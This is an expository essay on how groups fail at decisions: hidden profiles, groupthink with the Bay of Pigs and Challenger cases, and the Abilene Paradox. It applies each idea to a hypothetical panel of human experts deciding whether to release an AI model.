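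Members misremembered about 13% of what they had read, for instance by recalling a negative rating as positive. When the fact was shared, another member usually noticed, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such mistakes. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared fact, because no other member had read it. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the wrong candidate, so correction keeps the case for that candidate accurate while uncorrected mistakes weaken the case for the right one. Lightle and colleagues estimate that if groups had corrected mistakes about unshared facts as often as mistakes about shared ones, their success rate would have risen from 35% to about 67%. Bias in what people remembered mattered much less, lowering the success rate by at most five or six percentage points.

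This makes the time that groups spend on shared facts look more useful, because they use some of it to work out which version of a fact is correct. It also suggests that good note-taking wouldn't solve the panel's problem. The biologist can bring her files, but if she has misread which version of the model she tested, none of the other three can catch the mistake.

The perfect score with information sheets is harder to apply to a release panel. Lightle's students had to add up dollars, so anyone with the full list could demonstrate the answer. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants also had a complete record, but they had to judge how much each fact mattered, and most of them failed. A release panel has to make the same kind of judgment, because there is no formula for how many successful test results one broken promise to a regulator outweighs.

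### What the combined studies found

Groups facing a hidden profile have failed to find the best option in many laboratory studies. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Brodbeck and colleagues put the usual success rate of groups without special help between 0% and 30%, across tasks including medical diagnosis and criminal investigation.

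Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* covers a wider range of research, with 72 studies of 4,795 groups, including working teams that faced no hidden profile. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation with performance was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had known and 0.32 for talking openly in general. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same contrast in an experiment on choosing the winner of a teaching award. Discussing unshared facts improved the decision, while discussing shared facts made no difference.

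These correlations probably overstate the link between information sharing and performance. When Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch looked only at objective measures of performance, such as profit or a score in a simulation, the correlation fell to 0.21. People who think their team did well may also remember it as sharing information openly. Even so, the relationship stayed positive for every kind of task the researchers examined.

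Two of their other results are more worrying for an interdisciplinary team. The preference for discussing shared facts was stronger on judgement tasks (0.86) than on tasks with a demonstrable answer (0.62), although the higher figure comes from only four studies. Teams also shared more information when their members were alike, or when more of them could have reached the right decision without discussion. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch conclude that the teams that would gain most from sharing information share the least.

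### What different disciplines add

In most hidden-profile experiments, members have different facts but understand them in the same way. Any of Stasser and Titus's students could recognize a point in candidate A's favor. Specialists in different fields often lack this common understanding.

Cronin and Weingart (2007), in *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, use the term "representational gaps" for differences in how team members understand the task and what success requires. On the release panel, the machine-learning researcher may think the job is to measure what the model can do, while the security specialist considers how an opponent could get in. The biologist asks which laboratory step still stops an amateur, and the lawyer asks what the company could defend afterwards. All four would say they are deciding whether the model is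 safe, but Cronin and Weingart argue that people in this position are trying to solve incompatible problems, and that conflict is the likely result.

A gap of this kind can make a fact useless even after someone has shared it. Suppose the biologist reports that the model correctly explained how to rescue a failed cell culture. She takes this to mean that a barrier to misuse has fallen. A colleague who thinks in terms of test scores hears only that the model answered another question correctly, which sounds like good news. Everyone has heard the fact, but only the biologist knows what it implies.

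*Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* (2024) reports two laboratory studies of these gaps. The gaps harmed verbal and nonverbal communication and led to more personal conflict, which was associated with worse performance. The harm went beyond what differences in thinking would explain, so a team whose members think differently can apparently avoid most of it if they understand the problem in compatible ways. Two laboratory studies are limited evidence, though, and professionals who have worked together for years may have closed some of their gaps.

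Differences in what team members know can go unnoticed because the same word can mean different things in different fields. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in 10,000 harmful requests. The machine-learning researcher calls the risk low because a single request rarely gets through. The security specialist calls it high because an attacker can send 10,000 requests overnight. If the attempts are independent, the sampling formula gives that attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Both accept the failure rate but disagree about the risk, and if the minutes record only "risk: low", they leave out the specialist's reasoning.

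"Bias" is at least as easy to misunderstand. A statistician means a systematic gap between an estimate and the truth, a lawyer is likely to think of unfair treatment, and a machine-learning engineer may mean a number that a neural network adds at each of its units. "Safety" causes confusion even among people who all work on dangerous things. Biologists often use "biosafety" for preventing accidents and "biosecurity" for preventing deliberate misuse, whereas an AI company may call both "safety". When the panel hears that the model passed its safety tests, each member may assume a different list of tests, so what seems to be a shared fact may be four different beliefs. This mistake is especially hard to catch because nobody disagrees that the model passed.

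Disciplines also differ in prestige. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* reports that leaders, experts and people of high status discuss more unshared information than others, since they have less need to prove themselves. This means they have a higher p in the formula. If the machine-learning researcher has a 70% chance of mentioning what only he knows and the lawyer has a 30% chance, the panel will hear about odd test behaviour more than twice as often as about broken promises, regardless of which matters more. At a company that builds AI models, the people who build them probably have the most standing, so information known only to an expert from another field is less likely to come up.

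Outnumbering other members can have the same effect as prestige. Suppose the company adds two more machine-learning researchers to the panel. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all three researchers know comes up 66% of the time, against 30% for one that only the biologist knows. The three can also vouch for one another, and they are likely to settle their view over lunch before the meeting. The panel has then split into a subgroup with its own common ground and some individuals with none. This can happen without hostility, although people who already see colleagues from another profession as "them" will presumably volunteer even less.

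### Are hidden profiles too artificial?

One objection to this research is that the experimenters distribute the facts so that the ones every member knows favor the wrong choice. Outside the laboratory, shared knowledge is often a good guide, and then a group can choose well without pooling what only individual members know. The low success rates measure how groups perform when shared knowledge is misleading, but not how often real teams face that situation.

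AI release decisions may have this structure more often than most decisions. The facts that everybody knows are largely the results of tests that the company planned in advance and reported. When someone notices an unexpected result or a new attack, they may still be the only one who knows about it by the time of the meeting. Bad news therefore has some tendency to be private, though specialists also hold private facts that favour release and many that do not matter.

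The complaint applies less to the finding that groups dwell on information they share. In an experiment with senior business executives, the members looked up their own information about job candidates instead of being given a misleading selection. They still mentioned facts most often when all of them had found them, less often when only some had, and least often when only one had. The cause may have been partly different, since facts that appeal to many people are found by more of them and may also seem more worth discussing.

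Another objection is that real colleagues know who the expert is. Everyone on the release panel knows which member is the biologist, whereas students who have just met don't know whom to ask about what. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when all members had the same clues. When each member held unique clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers combined their opinions. Brodbeck and colleagues also cite experiments in which groups discussed more unshared information when members knew one another's areas of expertise, which is why assigning expert roles is a popular remedy.

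So the laboratory results probably exaggerate the problem for established teams. They are a better guide to a panel that a company assembles for one decision, with a biologist on a short contract and a lawyer from another floor. Knowing who the expert is solves only part of the problem. The others can ask the biologist about biology, but they can't ask about a laboratory step they have never heard of, so she has to realise that it matters to them. Brodbeck and colleagues add that experts tend to discuss topics outside their specialty, where they mostly talk about what everyone already knows.

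The failure in these experiments doesn't require anyone to be afraid of speaking. Stasser and Titus's students had no boss in the room and no friendships to protect, and they still left most of A's good points out of the decision. In Gruenfeld's experiment, the groups with closer ties made better use of private clues, which counts against the view that closeness makes a group unwise.

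## The view that close-knit groups suppress their own doubts

The psychologist Irving Janis thought that closeness often made capable groups unwise. His book *Groupthink* begins with a question that President John F. Kennedy asked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest people in American government, so stupidity was a poor explanation. Janis read the records of this and other disasters, including Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and concluded that the groups responsible had put loyalty to earlier decisions ahead of critical thinking.

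Janis called this groupthink, after the "newspeak" of George Orwell's *1984*, and meant the word to sound unpleasant. He thought that people in a close group feel accepted, so they worry less about being punished for disagreeing, but they also hate to cause disunity, which inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Under groupthink, the release panel's biologist persuades herself that her fact isn't worrying, whereas in a hidden profile she still believes it is, even if it never affects the decision. Janis thought members do this to protect their self-esteem and one another's morale while they share responsibility for a grave decision.

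### From cohesion to bad decisions

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the full model as a causal chain. Certain conditions produce a drive to agree, which leads to eight symptoms, then to seven defects in decision-making, and finally to a low chance of success. Cohesion is the one condition that Janis considered necessary, though he did not think it was enough by itself. Two other sets of conditions make groupthink more likely:

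- Structural faults. The group is cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no habit of working methodically, or its members share a background and ideology.
- A stressful situation. The group faces a serious threat and sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or its confidence is low because of recent failures, a very hard task or a lack of morally acceptable options.

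Janis illustrated the symptoms with episodes from his cases.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | When Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be just off Honolulu |
| Collective rationalisation | Officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks, and that four more would do it if six did not |
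| Belief in the group's own morality | President Johnson's advisers included civilian casualties in a checklist for choosing targets, which Janis suspected made them feel justified |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers assumed that Fidel Castro was not clever enough to put down an uprising |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubter at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger opposed the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum but raised only timid questions in meetings |
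| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two of his senior ministers supported the same invasion plan with widely differing assumptions about it |
| "Mindguards", who keep bad news from the group | Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

The defects are the observable flaws in the group's work. The group considers too few options and objectives, fails to examine the risks of its preferred option, and never reconsiders the ones it rejected. It also searches poorly for information, favours facts that support its choice, and makes no contingency plans. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the model, which helps explain why few researchers have tried to test all of it at once.

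### Two decisions by the same people

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. The plan relied on three false assumptions: that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force before the landing, that a brigade that small could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he could not suppress revolts inside Cuba. Faulty intelligence was partly to blame, but Janis stresses that none of Kennedy's advisers even questioned the CIA's planners about these assumptions.

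Janis traced this silence to how the group worked. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but whenever somebody raised a doubt, he let the CIA's representatives refute it immediately instead of asking whether others shared it. He invited Senator J. William Fulbright to speak against the plan, then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. At the most important meeting, he asked the members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. His brother Robert had taken Schlesinger aside at a party and told him the president had made up his mind.

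Eighteen months later, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy turned to essentially the same advisers but ran the discussions differently. In *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, a review written for the CIA that also covers Janis's book, Ermarth notes that Kennedy stayed out of deliberations to avoid intimidating his subordinates, and that the group could reopen its decisions. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Group Decision Making* add that the group consulted many outsiders, worried about moral questions and avoided a stereotyped view of the Soviets. It settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviets withdrew the missiles. Janis based many of his proposals for preventing groupthink on this case.

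The comparison is persuasive because a lack of ability can't explain why the same people did so much worse the first time. But it can't show that cohesion caused the failure, because the group was cohesive both times. Kennedy led it differently the second time, and it followed different procedures. The advisers had also recently seen what happens when nobody asks questions, and they now faced a possible nuclear war. Ermarth observes that Janis mentions the effect of that threat almost as an aside.

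The missile crisis may be only a partial example of good process. In a 1989 reanalysis, Clark McCauley divided it into two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then considered carefully what form it should take.

The Bay of Pigs also fits Janis's theory imperfectly, because the theory is mainly about people who come to believe what the group believes. Schlesinger still believed his objections but kept quiet, and he later reproached himself for it. McCauley concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, two of Janis's best-known cases, both involved compliance, meaning that members went along in public without being privately convinced.

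### Directive leaders matter more than friendship in the laboratory

If Janis was right, cohesive groups should make worse decisions than other groups when his other conditions for groupthink are met. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, count fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years. Most of the experiments used students.

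Matie Flowers (1977) formed 40 groups of four, some of friends and others of strangers. She trained some leaders to welcome every view and others to press for their own solutions. The groups then discussed a school facing several crises, including money problems and a possible teachers' strike. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts in the case, but groups of friends behaved no differently from groups of strangers. Flowers suggested that cohesion should perhaps be dropped from groupthink theory.

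Carrie Leana (1985) compared groups of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks with groups of strangers, 52 groups in all. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which of five employees a company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's choice, although their members privately agreed with it less. The strangers censored themselves more than the classmates did, the opposite of what researchers expected from the theory.

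Janis has a partial defence, because he himself said that people in close groups are less afraid to speak. On his account, they censor themselves without noticing, so they would report little of this on a questionnaire. But the classmates in Leana's study also brought more facts into the discussion, and a theory about suppressed doubts does not easily explain that.

The best laboratory evidence for Janis's view comes from *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), in which Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues put 180 students into groups of three and varied cohesion and threat separately. The cohesive groups wore name tags with a group name and spent five minutes listing what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. To create a threat, the researchers filmed some groups and warned them that recordings of groups that worked badly would be shown in training classes.

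Each group had to fix an assembly line on which an ageing worker named Joe kept falling behind. The obvious answer, removing Joe from his station, scores only 3 on a 7-point scale. Rotating the workers every hour so that work never piles up scores 7. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Under threat, cohesive groups scored about 1.5 points lower than non-cohesive groups. Without a threat, they scored about 1.1 points higher, although that difference was not statistically significant. So cohesion may help or harm depending on whether the group is under threat, which would explain why studies that ignored threat found so little effect.

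In a further experiment, cohesive groups under threat made better decisions when the researchers played music and told them it would probably hurt their performance. The music had not hurt performance in earlier trials, but it gave the groups an excuse for failing. Turner and colleagues infer that threatened groups put effort into protecting their good opinion of themselves, and that they think better once they no longer need to.

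The poor decisions did not come with the symptoms that Janis described. Members of cohesive groups reported less self-censorship, and they did not consider fewer alternatives. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly as those with both. The experiment supports Janis's link between his proposed causes and poor decisions, but offers little support for the steps he proposed in between.

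Won-Woo Park (2000) tried to test the entire model. He had 64 groups of four students play roles in a 50-minute decision exercise, and measured all 24 variables. According to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), only two of the 23 relationships Park tested were statistically significant in the predicted direction, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. If none of the relationships existed and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one of the 23 would look significant by chance. Two is barely more than that, but the seven results in the opposite direction are hard to explain by chance. Park still described Janis's predictions as "only partially correct", which Aldag thinks is far too generous.

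Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews 11 laboratory studies and is much more sympathetic to the theory than Aldag. He still finds weak or no support for a link between cohesion and the symptoms of groupthink, but fairly consistent support for the claim that leaders do harm when they promote their own solution. He also cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, which combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. It did find signs that cohesion harmed decisions in larger groups when it meant that members liked one another, rather than that they were committed to the task or proud of the group.

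### Testing the historical cases

Laboratory experiments with students cannot reproduce the stakes of deciding whether to invade a country, so researchers have also studied historical decisions. Philip Tetlock, later known for his forecasting tournaments, and his colleagues made the most thorough attempt in 1992. They examined ten decisions, including the seven Janis had studied in detail. For each one, they rated how well a fixed set of statements about group behaviour matched historians' accounts. They then compared these ratings with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making.

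Tetlock and colleagues' results agreed with Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases and supported much of his causal chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the drive to agree, which was linked to the symptoms of groupthink, which were linked to defective decisions. But cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to the drive to agree, and Tetlock and colleagues proposed a simpler model that left them out.

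This result is weaker evidence against cohesion as a cause of groupthink than it first appears. McCauley found cohesion and external threat were high in every decision he examined, including the good ones. A condition that is always present cannot explain why some groups succumbed and others did not, even if it is necessary. To test Janis's claim, historians would also need to study groups of policymakers who were not close, and none of these decisions involved such a group.

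The other conditions do not distinguish groupthink from careful decisions very well either. By McCauley's count, the Pearl Harbor group had three of the eight conditions for groupthink, while the group that carefully chose the blockade in the Cuban missile crisis had five. Esser describes a similar mismatch in the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. Most of the conditions were present, but researchers found no symptoms of groupthink, which they attributed mainly to the jury's methodical procedure.

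Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored American decisions in 19 international crises for the seven defects and found that decisions with more defects had worse outcomes. This makes it plausible that careful procedures matter in real crises, but it doesn't show whether close relationships caused the defects.

### A label for failure

Aldag and Fuller's most serious criticism is that most support for groupthink comes from researchers who started with a disaster and then looked for the symptoms. Suppose nobody objected at the final meeting in 16 of 20 failed projects and in 64 of 80 successful ones. Silence was equally common in both groups, at 80%, so it doesn't explain the failures, but a researcher who studied only the failed projects couldn't discover this.

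Hindsight makes this worse. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision turned out badly infer that the group made it badly. Whether a short, friendly meeting looks like groupthink or good teamwork then depends on how the project turned out.

Janis set a much higher standard for diagnosing groupthink than most people who use the term. In 1989 he wrote that an analyst must find "practically all" of the symptoms, along with the conditions that precede them and the defects that follow. Many published cases fall well short of this. One study that Esser reviews applied the theory to three factory work groups after identifying two or three symptoms in each. Aldag notes that writers have since blamed groupthink for events ranging from the Salem witch trials to Brexit, and that Dominic Cummings, formerly the British prime minister's chief adviser, used the word 15 times in his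 evidence to Parliament about Covid-19.

Bertram Raven (1974) studied the Watergate cover-up and found that President Nixon's aides were not a close-knit group and that many of them disliked one another. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were five men, not the 12 Raven had examined, and that those five had been cohesive at the time. He may have been right, but a theory becomes very hard to refute if its defenders can change who counts as the group after seeing the evidence.

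Other explanations also fit the original cases. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* suggests that Kennedy's and Nixon's advisers tried to outdo one another in taking extreme action against an enemy, a different motive from wanting to agree. Roderick Kramer (1998) drew on declassified documents about the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam and emphasised political motives. A president who worries about looking weak may choose a bad plan even after a frank discussion.

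The charge does not apply equally to all research on groupthink. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran was not a case of groupthink, so their method did not label every disaster groupthink. An earlier, more casual analysis of the same mission had found all eight symptoms.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching in the cold. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald of Thiokol recalls hearing that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) and worrying about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the engineers' case during a teleconference.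 Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves and withdrew the company's objection.

Textbooks often present this as groupthink, and the label partly fits, because the managers pressured dissenters and the final recommendation looked more unanimous than it was. But the engineers stated their doubts openly to people who could stop the launch. The participants also belonged to two organisations and were talking by telephone from different states, so they were hardly the close-knit group that Janis had in mind.

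Researchers disagreed about which symptoms of groupthink were present in the Challenger case. Moorhead and colleagues (1991) found all eight in the presidential commission's report on the accident. Esser (1995), working mainly from the same report, found five, and did not find an illusion of invulnerability or stereotyping of outsiders. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* includes both of those among its examples of why social scientists blamed groupthink.

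Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tried to be more systematic by coding 88 statements in the report. They counted twice as many for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose in the 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller object that any group converges as it approaches a decision, good or bad. Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that they had no comparison group and that the defects they found might fit any theory of poor decision-making.

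The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat abnormal results as acceptable because nothing terrible has followed from them. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* (Hond, 2025) describes how engineers studied the problem and added a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept coming back. Each safe return made the damage look like a known and tolerable risk. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

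Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 missions before this one without losing a crew. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96^24). The record was too short to show whether the shuttle was fairly safe or would lose a crew once in 25 flights.

Vaughan's account also explains why the engineers' open objection failed. By 1986, NASA's managers were used to seeing some O-ring damage, so they wanted proof that the cold made this launch different. Hond notes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade them. The engineers were already speaking up, so encouraging them to do so would have done little. They needed a rule that treated missing data as a reason to delay the launch.

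The two explanations can both be partly true, since managers are more likely to pressure a dissenter when his warning resembles earlier ones that no disaster followed. But Vaughan's explains more, because it covers the years in which NASA's standards slipped as well as the final evening. Standards at a company that releases AI models could slip in the same way. If its last three models sometimes behaved oddly in tests but caused no known harm after release, the panel may treat the same behaviour in the fourth as normal, even if its members barely know each other.

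### What Janis's defenders reply

Defenders of the theory argue that laboratory studies have never tested it fairly. Park's students were playing roles, and their choices had no real consequences. Most experimental groups consist of people who have just met, and Turner and colleagues doubt that even a few friends working on a task see themselves as a group in the sense that Kennedy's advisers did. Janis was thinking of people who badly wanted to remain in a prestigious circle. According to Raven, Nixon's aides wanted this too, even though they disliked one another.

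The complaint is reasonable, and Aldag and Fuller share much of it. They point out that no experiment has used military strategists, politicians or other people who make such decisions for a living. But if the experiments are too artificial to refute the theory, they can't support it either, and the theory then rests almost entirely on case studies that researchers selected because something had gone wrong. Leana's groups had also worked together for 15 weeks, which is longer than many real panels last.

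A related reply is that researchers have measured the wrong kind of cohesion. In a 1993 experiment by Bernthal and Insko, groups held together by social and emotional ties showed more signs of groupthink than groups held together by commitment to the task. *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) reports that commitment to the task generally has a stronger positive link with performance than friendship does. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups with strong task cohesion assembled more "moon tents" than groups without it. Assembling objects differs greatly from judging risk, but these results suggest that managers have no reason to discourage a team from caring about its work.

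Robert Baron (2005) argued that the symptoms of groupthink are real but don't require most of the conditions Janis proposed. He argued that people suppress dissent and exaggerate agreement in all sorts of ordinary groups, including ones that are not especially cohesive or in crisis. *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) calls this the ubiquity model. The model replaces Janis's conditions with three others: members identify with the group, their discussions have produced a clear norm about what to think, and they have little confidence in their ability to handle the problem alone.

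Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s make this view easy to believe. He asked people which of three lines matched another in length, a question that almost everyone answers correctly alone. He seated each subject among actors who had agreed to give the same wrong answer. Bain's *How group dynamics affect decisions* recounts that almost 75% of the subjects went along with the group, a figure that counts anyone who did so at least once. Most answers were still correct, but many subjects contradicted what they could see even though they were among strangers, with no friendship to protect and nothing at stake.

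Baron's version is easier to defend than Janis's, but it explains less. If nearly every group feels pressure to agree, that pressure alone can't explain why one group chose the Bay of Pigs invasion and another chose the blockade. Baron's version also doesn't establish how often the pressure does harm, since groups that agree quickly are often right.

Little new evidence has emerged to settle the dispute. Aldag wrote in 2022 that the shortage of direct tests had become more apparent since the 1990s. He suspects the theory's fame is part of the reason, because researchers who confirm it are telling people what they think they already know, and those who contradict it struggle to be heard.

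### Which parts of the model hold up

Asch showed that pressure to agree can affect people even when the right answer is in front of them. A release panel rarely has such an obvious answer, so its members have more reason to doubt themselves and defer to others.

The case against directive leaders is also fairly strong. Flowers and Leana both found that groups consider less when the leader pushes a solution, and Fodor and Smith (1982) found much the same for leaders with a strong need for power. Aldag and Fuller point out that part of this is true almost by definition, because a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. Leana's result goes further, since her groups tended to adopt a choice that members privately doubted. The experiments have mostly failed to show that directive leaders make the final decision worse. Whether they do may depend on how good the leader's idea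 is.

Fewer experiments have tested insulation. Esser found only one laboratory study, which followed 45 student teams in a management game. The insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they also consulted experts more often, which the theory does not predict. The historical evidence is better. McCauley named insulation as one of the best predictors of groupthink, along with leaders who promote their own view and members who resemble one another. Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 33 international decisions and also found that structural faults mattered.

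The evidence does not support cohesion as the general cause of groupthink. Groups of friends or classmates usually did no worse than groups of strangers, and were sometimes more open with one another. Turner and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the narrower claim that a group with a strong shared identity may decide badly when its reputation is threatened. That claim needs testing on professionals with something to lose. In the meantime, a company checking whether its release panel is vulnerable would learn more by asking whether the chair announces a preference first, and whether anyone outside the company can challenge the panel's reasoning, than by asking how well its members get along.

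## The view that groups fail to notice that they agree

Groupthink requires people to talk themselves into a bad plan, but Jerry Harvey argued in *The Abilene Paradox* (1974) that a group can adopt one without convincing anybody. Harvey, a management professor, was playing dominoes with his wife and her parents in Coleman, Texas, on a 104°F (40°C) afternoon. His father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner, in a car without air conditioning. His wife called it a great idea, Harvey said it sounded good to him, and his mother-in-law said that of course she wanted to go. They got home four hours later, dusty and exhausted after a bad meal. His mother-in-law then admitted that she would rather have stayed home, and the others said the same. Her husband had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

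Harvey also describes a small industrial company, which he calls Ozyx, that had put much of its research budget into one project. The president, the vice-president for research and the research manager each told a consultant in private that the project would fail because the technology it needed was not available. Each also thought that continuing it could ruin the company, but none had told the others. The president worried about bad press and about his vice-president, who had an ulcer and had staked his reputation on the project. The vice-president expected to lose his job if he questioned it. The research manager thought both of his superiors were too committed to listen, so he wrote vague progress reports slanted towards good news.

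At the budget meeting, all three praised the project and voted to continue it for another year. They did not discuss their doubts until about eight months later, when the company was close to collapse. It missed a payroll and spent two years cutting staff and costs.

The manager's reports show how this kind of mistake can sustain itself. He wrote hopefully because he thought his superiors believed in the project, and his hopeful reports gave them reason to think he did too.

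### Six symptoms and a chain of fears

Harvey called this a failure to manage agreement and listed six symptoms:

1. Members privately agree about what the problem is.
2. They privately agree about what would solve it.
3. They do not tell one another this, and often say the opposite.
4. Because they have misled one another, they make a decision that none of them wants.
5. When it goes badly, they become angry, retreat into small groups of people they trust, and blame their superiors or other groups.
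6. If they never deal with the way they reached the decision, the cycle repeats and gets worse.

The first two symptoms distinguish an Abilene Paradox from an ordinary quarrel, but they are the hardest to observe. Harvey offered a questionnaire with eight statements, covering, for example, whether members soften their positions in meetings and complain afterwards that they did not say what they meant. Another statement describes friends agreeing over coffee about what the organisation should do. That is weak evidence of wider agreement, because the engineers and the lawyers may each agree among themselves while the two groups want opposite things.

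Harvey proposed that people act against their own judgement because the thought of doing what they know they should makes them intensely anxious. He called this action anxiety. It comes from negative fantasies about losing their jobs or being branded disloyal, which also give them an excuse for doing nothing. The fantasies have some basis, since organisations do sometimes punish people who speak up. Harvey thought that people fear separation from others most, and that to escape a possible rejection now, they choose a course that makes a worse one almost certain. The vice-president at Ozyx kept quiet to protect his position, and so helped prolong a project whose failure would bring dismissals and blame.

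Fear explains the vice-president's behavior better than it explains that of Harvey's family. Harvey's father-in-law proposed the trip out of kindness, and the president of Ozyx was partly protecting a colleague's health. In an online experiment with more than 600 participants, Flores, Mannahan and Sohn (2023) found that people who cared more about others were more likely to end up in an Abilene Paradox, especially if they did not speak first. Consideration for others may therefore explain some of what Harvey attributed to fear, which matters for a panel whose members like and respect one another.

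### Hidden doubts and lost doubts

The Abilene Paradox differs from groupthink in what happens to members' doubts. People often treat the two as the same because both end with a group united behind a bad plan.

| | Groupthink | Abilene Paradox |
|---|---|---|
| What members privately think when they vote | They have come to favour the plan | They still oppose it |
| What they think about their colleagues | Mostly correctly, that the others favour it too | Wrongly, that the others favour it |
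| Result of a secret ballot | The plan passes | The plan fails |
| What the group lacks | Criticism that would change members' minds | Knowledge of what its members already think |

A secret ballot would also approve the release in the hidden profile described earlier, because each of the four panel members honestly prefers it. Counting private opinions would be enough only in the Abilene Paradox, where each member already holds the right answer.

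Real cases fit the table less neatly. Janis's list of symptoms includes self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity, and both involve members who still have doubts. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) treats that illusion as an example of people misreading their group. Harvey went further and wrote that he would call many of Janis's cases mismanaged agreement. The Bay of Pigs only partly supports him. Schlesinger hid his objections, but an Abilene Paradox would require most of Kennedy's advisers to have privately opposed the invasion, and Janis's account suggests that several supported it for reasons they had never compared.

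Harvey also argued that much of the group pressure people report is imaginary. His example was the scene in Western films where a lone sheriff with a pistol holds off a lynch mob of several hundred. Harvey reasoned that one pistol could not stop so many people if they really wanted a hanging, so most of them did not want one and used the gun as an excuse to go home. This is weak evidence, because the scene is fictional and someone who wants a hanging may still not want to be the first one shot.

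### When silence looks sensible

Silence does not require strong emotions. Suppose five reviewers are deciding whether to release an AI model, and three objections will stop it. All five privately object, but each thinks there is only a 20% chance that any given colleague does. A reviewer who speaks up needs at least two of her four colleagues to join her, and she puts the chance of that at:

1 − 0.8^4 − (4 × 0.2 × 0.8^3) ≈ 18%

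If stopping the release is worth 10 to her, and speaking up would lose her goodwill worth 3, her expected gain of 1.8 is smaller than her loss, so she says nothing. The other four make the same calculation, and the model is released with unanimous approval, although all five could have stopped it by saying what they thought.

Even the 1.8 is a little too high, because it includes cases in which three or four colleagues object and would have stopped the release without her. Her objection changes the result only if exactly two others object, so its value is about 1.5.

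If one reviewer speaks anyway, the next needs only one more ally among the remaining three. Even if she still gives each of them a 20% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one will is 49%, so speaking brings her an expected gain of 4.9 against a loss of 3. Once she has objected too, a third reviewer can stop the release alone. Only the first objection looks as if it would lose more than it gains, and making it gives the other reviewers enough reason to object.

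Harvey's remedy depends on someone who suspects a false agreement speaking first. That person calls the key people together, admits to having said otherwise before, states his or her real view and asks for theirs. Harvey insisted on a group meeting because private conversations with one colleague at a time keep up the pretence with everyone else. He wrote that the solution can be almost absurdly quick if the diagnosis is right. But if the group really does disagree, the meeting exposes that, and whoever called it may suffer for it.

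Harvey acknowledged that speaking up was risky. One person who had done so told him that he had lost his job and later considered it the greatest day of his life, while another won a promotion. Harvey concluded that confronting the group is satisfying whatever happens afterwards. In the example, such satisfaction would make speaking up easier. But he drew this conclusion from conversations with people who had chosen to speak, who presumably minded the risk least.

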